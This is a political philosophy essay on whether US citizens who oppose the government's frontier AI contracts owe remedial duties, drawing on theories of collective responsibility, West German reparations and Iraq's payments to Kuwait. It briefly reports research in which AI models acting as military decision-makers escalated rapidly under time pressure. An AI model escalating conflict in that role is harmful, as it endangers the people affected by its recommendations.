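# What citizens owe when they oppose their government's spending on frontier AI

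## The spending, the citizens who oppose it, and what a remedial duty is

Frontier AI spending is public money that buys, funds or guarantees the work of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States government spends this money mostly through its military. Some American citizens think the spending raises the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, but they cannot withhold their share of the money without breaking tax law. Once the government has committed the money, they might owe nothing, or they might have a duty to vote and march, or even to pay something out of their own pockets.

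Political philosophers have long argued over the more general question of when members of a state must help put right a wrong that the state did and they opposed. Such members may have a remedial duty, which is a duty to help stop, reduce or repair a wrong, whether or not one is to blame for it. How much that duty could require here depends partly on what the government has bought and how much it has paid, and the published sums need some explanation.

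### What governments buy, and what they have paid

On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office in charge of bringing AI into the US military, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had won its award a month before the other three. Each award had a ceiling of 200 million dollars, the most the government may pay under it. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO 2025), meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself rather than only answering, as a chatbot does. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a legal form that lets the Pentagon try something out without following most of the ordinary procurement rules.

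Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify what missions the prototypes were for. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defense. More details came out in September 2026, after The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for the contract papers and got more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Drawing on those pages, Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that the companies had agreed to build tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, and that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

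In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, arranged for all three branches of government to get Anthropic's Claude for one dollar (GSA 2025). The price is negligible, but the deal presumably makes later spending more likely. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on classified networks; OpenAI's own 2026 contract for such work drew protests and a boycott. Other democracies subsidize AI developers as well as buying from them. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, up to 240 million Canadian dollars to help it secure computing capacity. It is debatable whether Cohere is a frontier developer, but the subsidy directly funds a developer's capacity to build, which buying finished software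 does only indirectly.

When the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Pentagon, announced its award to OpenAI, it gave a ceiling of 200 million dollars and obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, 1,999,998 dollars. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, still listed only about 2.0 million dollars in obligations under that agreement, although the end date had moved to June 2027. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, last modified in August 2025, lists the same ceiling and the same 2.0 million dollars in obligations. These sums don't include everything the companies have received. According to HigherGov, US Cyber Command signed a separate agreement with OpenAI, worth 3.5 million dollars, in October 2025, and payments for classified work may well be made under contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

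Even at their ceilings, the awards are small compared with the money the developers get elsewhere. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) compares the four awards, which total 800 million dollars only if CDAO exercises every option, with the 40 billion that OpenAI alone had just raised from investors. In February 2026 the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Fortune (2026) judged that losing the contract was not a huge blow to a company on track for at least 18 billion dollars in revenue that year. It saw a larger worry in the accompanying "supply chain risk" label, which could drive away other customers.

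Much larger figures circulate, but they don't isolate spending on frontier AI. The best 2026 count of federal AI contracts, in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), is 7.2 billion dollars obligated, with a potential value of 91.8 billion. It covers any contract that mentions AI, from September 2023 to March 2026. Using the same data, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) attributed 98.9 percent of the potential value to the Defense Department. It listed Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors with the most contract value. These are software firms, contractors and a research organization, and none is a frontier developer. Some of their work includes frontier models, so part of the 7.2 billion presumably reaches frontier developers indirectly, but the totals don't separate that part out.

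The growth rate is less certain than the amount spent. Dawson and colleagues report obligations rising from 675 million dollars in 2024. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published a month later by the same three researchers, gives the starting figure as 355 million but keeps the growth rate of 966 percent, which fits only the 675 million figure. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reports 5.6 billion dollars of obligations in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and growth of just 6 percent. The two counts differ mostly because the teams used different definitions of AI.

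Spending on drones inflates the figures further. The fiscal 2026 defense budget allotted 13.4 billion dollars to "AI and autonomy". According to an article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, 9.4 billion of this was for unmanned aircraft, 1.7 billion for maritime systems and 1.2 billion for AI software. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* noted that the administration's plans for fiscal 2027 included nearly 54 billion for a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A citizen may have excellent reasons to object to autonomous weapons, but they are different from the reasons to object to frontier AI. Anyone who counts the drone money as spending on frontier AI overstates that spending many times over.

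Divided among roughly 340 million residents, the 7.2 billion dollars comes to about 21 dollars per person over two and a half years. The four Pentagon awards would cost about 2.35 dollars per resident if the government paid every one up to its ceiling. The obligations on record for OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards come to a little more than one cent per resident.

An opponent may also have trouble finding the money in a budget. In June 2026 the White House ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster but asked Congress for no dedicated funds. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complained that military commands therefore buy AI software out of the operations and maintenance accounts that also pay for training and upkeep. He acknowledges that his company sells such software, so he wants a separate budget line to protect the spending. An opponent should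 want one too, so that Congress could vote it down.

### The dispute over the spending

Critics object to how the military will use these systems and to how its contracts help the companies that build them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that deployment without guardrails "could have catastrophic consequences for our national security". Vincent also cited research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate rapidly under time pressure. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose greater safety and security threats than purpose-built military ones, and that the Pentagon had skipped the independent assessment such systems need. People who fear losing control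 of advanced AI add that government contracts give developers money, data and political protection, which speeds up a race they think should slow down. Defenders answer that the race will go on regardless. Doug Matty, then head of CDAO, said AI helps to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries", and defense officials warn that deciding more slowly than its opponents is enough to put a military in danger. The government can also set terms as a buyer. A bill from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to report thefts of their models within 72 hours and worrying model behavior within seven days.

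The small sums weaken the complaint about growth more than the complaint about use. A developer that earns billions from private customers would probably build much the same model without two million dollars from the Pentagon. Critics can reply that a government customer matters for more than its payments, since other buyers follow it and regulators hesitate to restrain a supplier of the armed forces, but nobody has measured this influence. As for use, a model that advises on targets does so because the military put it to that use, however little it cost.

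None of this settles who is right, and every duty discussed from here on depends on whether the spending imposes an unjustified risk on everyone. A government that gambles recklessly with other people's lives wrongs them even if no disaster follows, so a decade without one would not by itself prove the critics wrong. If the defenders are correct, there is no wrong to remedy, and a citizen who marches against the contracts is taking part in ordinary politics, which she is free to do or not.

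### Three citizens and four questions

A dissenter is a citizen who opposes the spending, whether or not they have acted on that view. Three American dissenters will serve as examples. The protester has marched against the contracts and written to her senators. The opposition voter voted in 2024 against the candidates responsible for the spending and has done nothing since. The non-voter was eligible to vote that year but did not, for reasons that could be good or bad.

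The opposition voter's case is a little less clear than it sounds, because a vote against Trump was not obviously a vote against buying frontier AI. Denford and colleagues found that the number of federal AI contracts roughly doubled under President Biden, from 472 in 2022 to 961 in 2024. They describe the Biden approach as adoption with risk management at its center, and the Trump approach as adoption first, with risk management in support. A vote against Trump was perhaps a vote for more safeguards, but no ballot directly offered a choice about whether to buy frontier AI.

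We can ask whether each of the three caused the wrong, whether they are to blame for it, whether others may make them pay toward repairing it, and whether they must now act. People tend to confuse these four questions, but a road accident shows that they can have different answers. Suppose a driver's brakes fail a week after a mechanic passed them, and his car goes through a garden wall. He caused the damage but isn't to blame for it. He or his insurer may still have to pay for the wall, and he certainly has to get out and warn the traffic behind him. A woman walking past didn't cause the damage and owes nothing for the wall, but if the driver is hurt, she has to call for help.

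A person is blameworthy if they can properly be morally criticized for what they did or failed to do. They are liable if the burden of repair may fairly fall on them, whether or not they are to blame. The road accident suggests that someone can be only one of these, or neither, and still have something they ought to do.

Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices*, thinks this often carries over from drivers to citizens. His example is institutional racism in the British police. He holds that British citizens have duties that other people lack to try to end the racist policies, to disown them, and to repair the damage, whether or not they caused the racism or deserve blame for it. Jubb starts from this intuition and does not argue for it. A reader who thinks that only the police and their ministers owe anything will want a reason why the rest of the public does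 too.

### Miller's six links

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political philosopher David Miller gives an account of who has a remedial duty, which is a duty to put right a bad situation that people are in. If everyone has the duty equally, each person can wait for someone else to act, and the victims get no help. Miller therefore looks for links that tie a particular person or group to the victims more closely than the rest of humanity, and he lists six.

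1. Moral responsibility: they brought the situation about in a way that deserves blame, for instance by recklessness or by neglecting a duty.
2. Outcome responsibility: the result flows from their own free choices closely enough that its costs should fall to them, even without fault. Someone lights a bonfire on a still evening, the wind turns, and the smoke ruins a neighbor's washing.
3. Causal responsibility: their conduct is part of the explanation, even by a route nobody could have foreseen.
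4. Benefit: they gained from what harmed the victims, without having done it.
5. Capacity: they are able to supply the remedy.
6. Community: they share a tie with the victims, such as family, work or nationality.

One link can be enough when nobody else has a better one. When several parties have links of different kinds, Miller gives no formula, so we have to judge how strong each link is. This is a weakness in a theory meant to settle who must act, because two fair-minded people can weigh the same links and disagree. But people using the theory at least have to say which link they are relying on.

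Moral responsibility is the link on which the three citizens differ. The protester is not at fault for contracts she has fought. The opposition voter is not at fault for his vote, though he may be for his silence since. Whether the non-voter is at fault depends on the reason for not voting. Someone who worked a double shift on election day is less at fault than someone who couldn't be bothered.

The three citizens hardly differ in how much they caused the spending. Each paid taxes, but the awards would have gone ahead without any one person's taxes, and no single vote would have changed the result in 2024. If any of them helped cause the spending, they did so only slightly, together with millions of others.

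Outcome responsibility looks stronger once one considers groups. Miller imagines a firm, owned and run by its workers, whose manufacturing process pollutes. Some of the workers propose a cleaner but more expensive process, and the majority votes them down. Miller holds that the minority must still bear its share of the cost of the pollution. They had a fair say, they draw the same pay as everyone else, and they can't take income from the common enterprise while leaving its damage to the others. If the firm is replaced with a democratic state, the argument applies directly to the opposition voter. It also applies to the protester, since protesting doesn't take her out of the enterprise.

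Jubb objects to treating a state like a firm. A worker can find another job, but most people never chose their state and could not easily leave it, and it shaped them before they could choose anything. He also doubts that benefiting from an injustice is enough by itself to create a duty to compensate its victims. If someone unjustly drives my competitor out of business, I gain, but I don't necessarily owe the competitor compensation. This doubt matters here because the gains from the spending are small and uneven. If the critics are right that the extra security is illusory, the remaining gains are some convenience in government offices and a little profit for citizens whose retirement funds hold shares in Google's parent company.

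Jubb proposes participation instead of benefit and endorsement. Citizens participate in a state's act when their intentional actions depend on and support its goals and constraints. This ties them to the state's public acts but not to officials' private wrongs, such as the sale of honors, for which only the sellers must answer. The 2025 awards look public by this test, since an official office made and announced them, using research money from the defense budget. The terms are harder to classify, because they came out only through a lawsuit and many remain redacted. Citizens can hardly support constraints that the government hides from them, so Jubb's test, as far as it applies here, ties them more firmly to the decision to buy than to whatever the redacted terms permit.

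When capacity is the link to a remedial duty, what a person did in 2024 doesn't matter. The protester knows how to organize, and the non-voter and the opposition voter can both vote in the next election. A congressional aide who privately opposes the contracts could do more than any of them. This link is uncomfortable for the protester because she seems to have more duties as a result of her skill and energy, while the non-voter seems to have fewer because he is idle.

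Community links all three to their fellow Americans, but the risk, if it is real, also falls on people in Lagos and Lima. Americans share only their humanity with those people, and that is not a special link. Anything Americans in particular owe to foreigners here must therefore rest on their membership in the state that does the spending.

Officials and company executives have stronger links than any of the three. They chose the spending, some of them profit from it, and they can stop it, so they should act first and carry the largest share of the burden. An ordinary citizen still owes a fair share, which is the part that would fall on one person if everyone who owed something did their part. Because so many people share the burden, that part may be modest. It is harder to say what a citizen owes when the officials and most other citizens do nothing.

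### Why prevention comes before repair

Miller wrote about people who are already deprived or suffering. A catastrophe from frontier AI has not happened, so his account has to be extended to cover it, and extending it changes what a remedy is. The three citizens could not pay for their part of the harm today, because there are no victims yet to compensate and no damages to divide.

Extending the duty from repair to prevention still seems sound. The reasons for repairing an injury are also reasons for preventing it, and they are usually stronger beforehand, since most people would rather keep a leg than receive money for losing it. With a catastrophe, the case for prevention is close to absolute, because the worst outcomes critics have in mind would leave too few people, or too little of a functioning economy, for anyone to compensate anyone. So the remedial duty, if there is one, is at this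 stage a duty to help stop or reduce the risk. A duty to repair applies where the spending has already done damage, for example through a bad targeting recommendation, and arguably where living under the risk itself harms people.

Citizens also have limited time to prevent the spending. The 2025 award lets the Pentagon pay OpenAI up to 200 million dollars, and public records showed about 198 million of that still unobligated in March 2026. The government may never spend the remainder, in which case blocking it would prevent nothing. But the Pentagon can still decide to pay out more until the agreement ends in June 2027.

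## West German reparations: must opponents of a wrong help pay for it?

In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay for part of the damage that the Nazis had done to Europe's Jews. The money came from taxpayers through the federal government, which taxed people who had spent years in Hitler's camps just as it taxed people who had voted for him. If it was fair to tax his opponents for this, then opposing a wrong does not free a citizen from helping to pay for it.

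### What West Germany agreed to pay

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, signed the main agreement in Luxembourg on 10 September. The two sides did not speak to each other during the ten-minute ceremony, according to that day's JTA news report, *West Germany Signs 822 Million Dollar Reparations Pacts with Israel Govt*. West Germany promised three billion marks to Israel and another 450 million to the Conference on Jewish Material Claims against Germany, which represented Jews living in other Western countries. JTA put the total at 822 million dollars over twelve years. West Germany had about 50 million people, so this came to roughly 70 marks each, or less than six marks a year.

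According to the official text in German History in Documents and Images' *Communiqué Regarding Restitution for Israel and the Jews* (1952), the money for Israel was to cover the cost of taking in Jewish refugees, and West Germany would pay "within the limits of its capacity". The agreement did not assign a monetary value to the lives lost. Countries that Germany had occupied got less. AICGS's *The September 1952 Reparations Agreement Between West Germany and Israel* (2019) explains that Israel is the only country to which West Germany granted formal reparations. A 1953 debt settlement postponed everyone else's claims until a peace treaty, and Israel avoided the delay only because its talks had started earlier.

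Many West Germans did not want to pay even this much. Adenauer met heavy opposition from his own cabinet, his coalition's members of parliament and the public. JTA's *Bonn Parliament Ratifies Pact with Israel* reported that parliament approved the agreement in 1953 by 238 votes to 34, with 86 abstentions. People who had opposed Hitler disagreed about whether they owed anything. The Social Democrats, who twenty years earlier had voted against giving Hitler dictatorial powers, voted to pay. The Communists, whom the Nazis had also persecuted, voted no, alongside several deputies whom JTA called "unreconstructed Nazis". Communists who had survived Hitler's prisons or returned from exile were by then running East Germany, and EBSCO's entry on the agreement notes that their government refused to accept any responsibility.

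### Jaspers and Arendt on members who objected

The philosopher Karl Jaspers had already taken up the problem in 1946. The Nazis had forced him out of his university post, and after the war he returned to Heidelberg and lectured on whether the German people were guilty. *The Question of German Guilt*, the published lectures, distinguishes four kinds of guilt. Criminal guilt belongs to people who broke specific laws, and courts decide who they are. Moral guilt concerns what a person did or let happen, which is for their own conscience and their friends to judge. Metaphysical guilt is close to what we now call survivor's guilt. A person may feel it for being alive when others were murdered, even if they could have done nothing to help.

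Jaspers held that political guilt falls on every member of a state, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship, because "everybody is responsible for the way he is governed" (quoted in Levine, *Jaspers on collective responsibility and polarization*). A people has to accept the consequences of what its state did, which for Germans included occupation and reparations, but political guilt doesn't call for individual punishment or shame. "Guilt" is a misleading word for this, since Jaspers was describing liability.

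Jaspers also meant political liability to cover people like himself. Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, cites a passage where Jaspers wrote that the individual lives "as a link in a chain" and cannot escape the influence of political conditions "even if he was in opposition". In his view, a people's politics and way of life shape each other, and nobody stands outside the process. This is a plausible account of how societies work, but an odd reason to make someone pay. If political conditions formed me without my consent, that sounds more like an excuse than a reason to owe anything. In a 1965 conversation with the publisher Rudolf Augstein, Jaspers said that most Germans who had failed to see what kind of state they lived in bore "only" political liability. That explains why their liability is milder than guilt, but not why a German who did see, and resisted, should be liable too.

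Hannah Arendt, who had studied under Jaspers, used the word "guilt" only for what an individual has done. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), an essay published after her death. In her view, political responsibility comes from belonging to a community, and members who disagree with its policies or campaign against them still share that responsibility. They can escape it only by leaving, and nearly everyone who leaves joins another community and becomes responsible for what that one does. An American who moved to Toronto to get away from the Pentagon's AI contracts would become answerable, in time, for Canada's subsidy to Cohere. Arendt thought that only refugees and stateless people were truly free of political responsibility. She had fled Germany in 1933 and been stateless for years, and she did not consider their position enviable.

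Schaap (2001), in *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, finds that Jaspers and Arendt agree on the main point, that citizens are liable because they belong to a political community, even if they are not to blame. Arendt adds that this is fair, because we enjoy what earlier members of our community achieved and so can hardly refuse what they owed. But a German whom the Nazis had jailed might reply that he had enjoyed very little, and neither Arendt nor Jaspers has a strong answer to that.

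### Stilz's argument from the rights of citizens

The political philosopher Anna Stilz looks for a firmer ground than membership alone in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011). She illustrates her theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and holds that American citizens owe a share of the compensation due to Iraqis even if they did not support the war. She argues that such citizens can have a liability she calls "task-responsibility", which is a duty to repair a situation that they didn't cause and that is not their fault.

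1. Everyone has an equal right to freedom. Stilz takes this from Kant, and it means independence from other people's arbitrary will.
2. We cannot secure this right if each of us decides what it requires and enforces our own view, because our views will clash. We need a common authority, much as two football teams that accept the offside rule still need a referee to apply it.
3. A state has that authority only if it takes each citizen's interests seriously. It must guarantee personal security, basic subsistence and freedom of belief and expression. It must also treat citizens equally in its system of private rights and give them a voice and a vote. Stilz calls this a "democratic legal state".
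4. When a democratic legal state makes a decision that could reasonably count as an interpretation of its citizens' rights, it acts with their authority. They don't have to agree with the decision, or to have agreed to join the state. The state is exercising rights that belong to them, as a guardian does for a ward who never hired her.
5. If someone else properly exercises my rights for me, the costs are mine as well as the gains. So citizens are liable for their state's wrongs, including those they opposed, and nobody has to show that they were at fault.

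The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The authority in that step is general, so citizens do not grant it separately for each decision. Stilz imagines a state that goes to war because it reasonably concludes that an evil regime is threatening its people with weapons of mass destruction. Even if the state turns out to have been gravely mistaken, she argues, its citizens are liable for the damage. She excludes acts that could not possibly count as an interpretation of anyone's rights.

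Nazi Germany met none of the conditions in the third step, so the argument does not apply to it. In *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, Jaspers and Augstein discuss a relevant distinction between a state that commits crimes and a "criminal state", which rejects the rule of law in principle and uses its statutes to subdue people. No German authorized the murders simply by being a German citizen. Those who supported the regime may owe a great deal, but they owe it because of what they did.

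Stilz's view can still explain why West Germans owed the taxes that funded reparations in the 1950s. The Federal Republic was, broadly, a democratic legal state, and its parliament voted to take on the debt. A taxpayer who had opposed the Nazis owed his share because a state acting with his authority had decided to pay. The same reasoning applies to a German Jew who had survived, stayed and paid these taxes, though nobody could sensibly call him liable for the Holocaust.

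Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, points out a problem with this explanation. If citizens must obey the laws of a democratic legal state, they must pay whatever taxes it sets, for whatever purpose. West German taxpayers would have owed just as much if the Bundestag had voted to send three billion marks to a country that Germany had never harmed. On this explanation, then, the earlier wrong has nothing to do with their duty to pay. Steinhoff adds that if the state forbade its citizens to compensate the victims, they would apparently have a duty not to compensate them.

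In a private reply that Steinhoff prints, Stilz wrote that where a state has no scheme for reparations, its citizens have a duty to campaign for one, and perhaps to pay compensation on their own initiative if the campaign fails. This makes the wrong matter again, since citizens have this duty only because their own state did the harm. Steinhoff doubts that someone whose liability comes from a duty to obey the state could have a duty to pay when the state prohibits it. He may be right about paying, but a democratic legal state by definition lets its citizens campaign, so they can press for reparations without disobeying it.

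### Nobody chose to join

Jubb's objection to Miller, that most people never chose their state, also applies to Stilz. She accepts that membership is involuntary, but thinks the worry looks "rarefied" once we consider the people whom states have harmed. If only willing members could owe anything, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines". Citizens would set up a powerful institution and disown the grave harm it did, and nobody would have to pay for that harm.

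Steinhoff thinks a theory can also spread liability too widely, turning states into "scapegoating machines" with innocent citizens as a new set of victims. He also notes that victims can get compensation from someone other than the citizens of the state that harmed them. Stilz told him that she had meant her remark about victims only as a reason to look for good grounds for citizens' liability, not as one of those grounds. That seems right, because a refugee's need in 1952 shows that somebody ought to have helped him, but not why a Social Democrat in Hamburg should pay before a banker in Zurich.

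The answer then depends on whether a state can act with my authority when I never gave it any. Steinhoff imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrolls him against his will, collects money from him under threat, and keeps him safer than the police do. One day the agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbor plans to shoot him, and takes the neighbor's gun. On calm reflection, Steinhoff would have to admit that he is better off with the agency. By Stilz's reasoning, he has therefore authorized it and must help pay for the gun, which he finds absurd.

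It is absurd that he should share the agency's debts if the only ground for authorization is that the agency is good for him. Stilz answers that authorization also rests on a duty to others, because we can respect each other's freedom only under a common law. This helps to distinguish a state from the agency, which takes one side in a quarrel between neighbors, while a democratic state makes law for both and lets both vote on it. Steinhoff objects that an agency could hold elections too. But an agency that governed both neighbors under laws they could both vote on would be a small state, and it would no longer be absurd for its members to share its debts.

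His point about foreigners is harder to answer. A common law may help me treat my fellow citizens justly, but it doesn't follow that I authorize whatever my state does to people abroad, who have no vote in it. Stilz needs another argument for those cases, which include war and most of the others that worry her.

### Voting against, and the limits of a mandate

Some people will grant all this but insist that they cannot have authorized what they voted against. Steinhoff goes further and denies that voting authorizes anything. A restaurant owner who gets to vote on which mafia boss will extort money from him doesn't authorize the extortion by choosing the lesser evil.

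Steinhoff also describes a jury in which eleven members vote to acquit a serial killer and one votes to convict. The law frees a defendant when the jury cannot agree, and the man kills again. It would be bizarre to tell the lone juror that she owes the victim's husband compensation. Steinhoff uses this example against Avia Pasternak, who bases liability on knowingly taking part in the state, but it is also awkward for Stilz.

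Stilz can say that the authority never came from the vote. A citizen who votes against a policy still lives under the arrangement that produced it, just as a team that protests a referee's call still has to play on. The juror surely owes nothing as a juror. But if the public compensates the husband, the money comes out of taxes, and her vote to convict gives her no obvious right to a refund. In much the same way, the opposition voter's vote clears him of blame for the policy but doesn't exempt him from his share of the public cost.

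Huseby raises a more serious difficulty in *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?* He argues that citizens do not authorize plainly illegal or unjust acts by their state, even in a democracy that meets Stilz's conditions. Suppose I hire an investor to manage my savings. If she buys shares that fall, I bear the loss. If she engages in insider trading without my knowledge, I am not liable merely because I hired her, since she has exceeded her mandate. Huseby thinks the same holds for states. Needing a state gives me a reason to prefer some state to none, but I would also prefer a decent state to a merely tolerable one, so it is unclear why that need should commit me to paying for my state's illegal wars.

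Huseby also notices an awkward result for her theory. The more dishonest a government is about its reasons for a war, the less credible it is that the war is an interpretation of its citizens' rights. Beyond some point, the citizens owe nothing because their government lied so much. This means that citizens must compensate the victims of an honest mistake but not the victims of a fraud, which is surely the wrong way round.

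Huseby allows that a state that does wrong in complete good faith may still be acting within its mandate, so its citizens may still be liable. He admits that it is hard to say exactly where the mandate ends, but Stilz also has to draw a line somewhere.

### Huseby's alternative: who can pay, and what paying encourages

Huseby thinks citizens can still be liable when their state exceeds its mandate, but on a ground other than authorization. On his view, the people who are morally responsible should pay first. If they can't or won't, the cost must fall on people who can afford it, people who can't, or the victims, and it is usually best that those who can afford it pay.

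Ability to pay alone would not single out the citizens of the state that did the harm, since many foreigners can also afford to pay. Huseby singles them out because citizens who expect to pay for their state's wrongs have a reason to keep it in check. Stilz mentions this incentive as a motive for her theory, whereas Huseby makes it a ground of liability in its own right. He exempts poor citizens who are not to blame from compensating victims who are better off than they are. He accepts that some people will have to pay through bad luck, but the victims have had worse luck, and he thinks people who can bear a cost should share it.

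Huseby's view fits West Germany's promise to pay, within its capacity, a poor state that was taking in destitute refugees. But liability could give ordinary opponents little incentive to keep the state in check, because they could do very little once Hitler was in power. Huseby says that where the incentive is weak, liability should pass to others who can pay, and the United States was much richer than West Germany in 1952. Few German voters in 1932 are likely to have worried about paying reparations two decades later, though the prospect of paying could encourage citizens to defend a democracy while they still have one. The incentive argument works best in a functioning democracy, where voters can change what the government does.

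Huseby also thinks that supporters of a wrong should pay before its opponents. Pasternak had argued that sorting taxpayers by their political views would set citizens against each other and be extremely difficult to administer. These are good practical reasons for charging all taxpayers the same regardless of their views. But if a government could easily charge the people who had pushed for the policy, Huseby would want it to do so.

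### When the bill is for AI

Suppose that in 2029 a Pentagon-funded AI model recommends the wrong target, people die, and Congress votes to compensate their families. The protester has marched against such contracts. May the government tax her to help pay the compensation?

Stilz's account probably allows the government to make opponents help pay. Buying software is an ordinary, lawful act for an elected government, and a government that misjudged the danger in good faith would be within its mandate. If officials knew of the danger and hid it behind redactions, they may have exceeded that mandate, and Huseby's account would then apply. Americans can afford to pay and can vote out the people who signed the contracts, so the incentive has some force. Protesters, opposition voters and non-voters would all have to help pay whatever the officials and companies at fault did not. Each share might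 be small, since a billion-dollar compensation fund would cost about three dollars per resident.

Kelly's account would be less harsh for the protester than Huseby's. Kelly notes that people may help fund an unjust intervention abroad only to avoid the penalties for tax evasion. Their small part and innocent motive may make them less blameworthy, but they can still acquire duties of repair. However, Kelly requires them to be enough at fault that it is better for them to bear the cost than for the victims or people who did nothing wrong to bear it. It is hard to find that much fault in someone who paid her taxes under threat of prosecution and spent her weekends protesting. Huseby's theory requires no fault, so it is easier for a treasury to apply.

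If Congress refused to compensate anyone, the dissenter might have a duty to campaign for compensation despite her earlier opposition, according to Stilz's reply to Steinhoff. Paying compensation would not fulfill the duties she has before the harm, just as a German who paid his reparations taxes in 1955 did not thereby help the neighbors whom the police had taken away in 1942. The incentive Huseby describes is also useful only if citizens act on it before the harm, and he does not work out how much each of them must do, or whether someone who has already protested must continue.

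## Iraq's payments to Kuwait: when is a citizen too cut off from the state to owe anything?

West Germany's parliament voted to pay for what the Nazis had done, but nobody asked Iraqis whether they wanted to pay for Saddam Hussein's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to pay while Saddam was still in power, and Iraq was still paying almost nineteen years after he fell. If some citizens are too cut off from their state to owe a share of its debts, Iraqis who lived under Saddam are the obvious candidates. It is harder to say whether a dissenter in a democracy is cut off in the same way or only feels that she is.

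### Thirty-one years of payments

In 1991 the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss, including environmental damage, that its invasion of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, companies and individuals. That May it set up the United Nations Compensation Commission to decide the claims, and a fund to pay them from a percentage of Iraq's oil export revenue.

Michael Gaffey's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) gives the final figures. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling 352 billion dollars. It awarded 52.4 billion, about 15 percent of that, to some 1.5 million claimants. Almost all of them were individuals, and the Commission paid them first. Many had simply fled Iraq or Kuwait, for which an individual got a fixed 2,500 dollars. But governments, companies and international organizations received 41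 billion of the 52.4 billion dollars. Iraq's government could comment on the claims, but nobody could appeal an award.

The percentage changed several times:

| Period | Share of oil export revenue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2000 | 30 percent | The Security Council's original ceiling |
| 2000 to 2003 | 25 percent | Iraqis' humanitarian needs |
| 2003 to 2014 | 5 percent | New terms after Saddam's fall, when the Council lifted sanctions |
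| December 2014 to 2017 | Nothing | The cost of Iraq's war against Islamic State |
| 2018 | 0.5 percent | A plan that Iraq proposed and Kuwait accepted |
| 2019 | 1.5 percent | The same plan |
| 2020 to January 2022 | 3 percent | The same plan |

The 2003 resolution bound every later Iraqi government to keep paying, unless that government and the governing council of the United Nations Compensation Commission agreed otherwise. In January 2022 the Commission (2022) announced its last payment, 629 million dollars to the government of Kuwait. TRT World's *UN ends Iraq's requirement to pay victims of Kuwait invasion* reported that the Security Council then voted unanimously to end Iraq's duty to pay.

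Most of the money was paid out after Saddam lost power. The three rounds of payments the Commission had made by 2003 totaled a little over 17 billion dollars, leaving about two-thirds of the total for later years. An Iraqi born in the month American troops entered Baghdad was eighteen when the last payment was made. Iraq had roughly 25 million people in 2003, so the full amount came to about 2,000 dollars per person. The West German agreements of 1952 cost about 16 dollars per person, a far lighter burden even after adjusting for half a century of inflation.

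No Iraqi was billed for the compensation. The fund took its share of the oil revenue before the government could spend it, so Iraqis lost whatever their government could no longer afford to buy. Such losses are rarely equal, because people who depend on public services lose more when a state spends less. The Security Council's reason for lowering the rate in 2000 suggests that it knew these people were going without.

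### The grounds that Pasternak considers first

The political theorist Avia Pasternak thinks it was wrong to make ordinary Iraqis pay. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), she asks when a state may pass the burdens of its wrongs on to its citizens. According to a review essay, *Citizenship as strict liability* (2022), she counts among these burdens compensation, further care for the victims, penalties, and steps to prevent the state from doing the same thing again. The preventive steps matter most for frontier AI spending at present.

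Pasternak considers each possible ground for sharing costs in turn. The philosopher Stephanie Collins sets these grounds out as a checklist in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*.

1. Blame. The people at fault pay in proportion to their fault. Pasternak prefers this wherever it is practical, but thinks it almost never is. The guilty are usually too few, or not guilty enough, to cover the whole bill. Sorting them out also uses up money that the state owes to others.
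2. Protection of rights. If the state did wrong in a reasonable attempt to protect its residents' rights, they share the cost roughly equally. This resembles Stilz's argument, though Pasternak expects it to apply only rarely.
3. Wealth. If the residents are rich and the wrong was egregious, they can again share the cost equally.
4. Benefit. People who gained from the wrong pay for it.
5. Association. If residents have a special tie to the victims, all residents share the cost equally. Pasternak applies this only to wrongs that a state does at home.

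None of these applies to an ordinary Iraqi. Saddam and his generals were to blame, but they presumably didn't own $52 billion that anyone could seize. The invasion protected nobody's rights. Iraqis were poor after a decade of sanctions, few can have gained from a seven-month occupation, and the victims were mostly foreigners.

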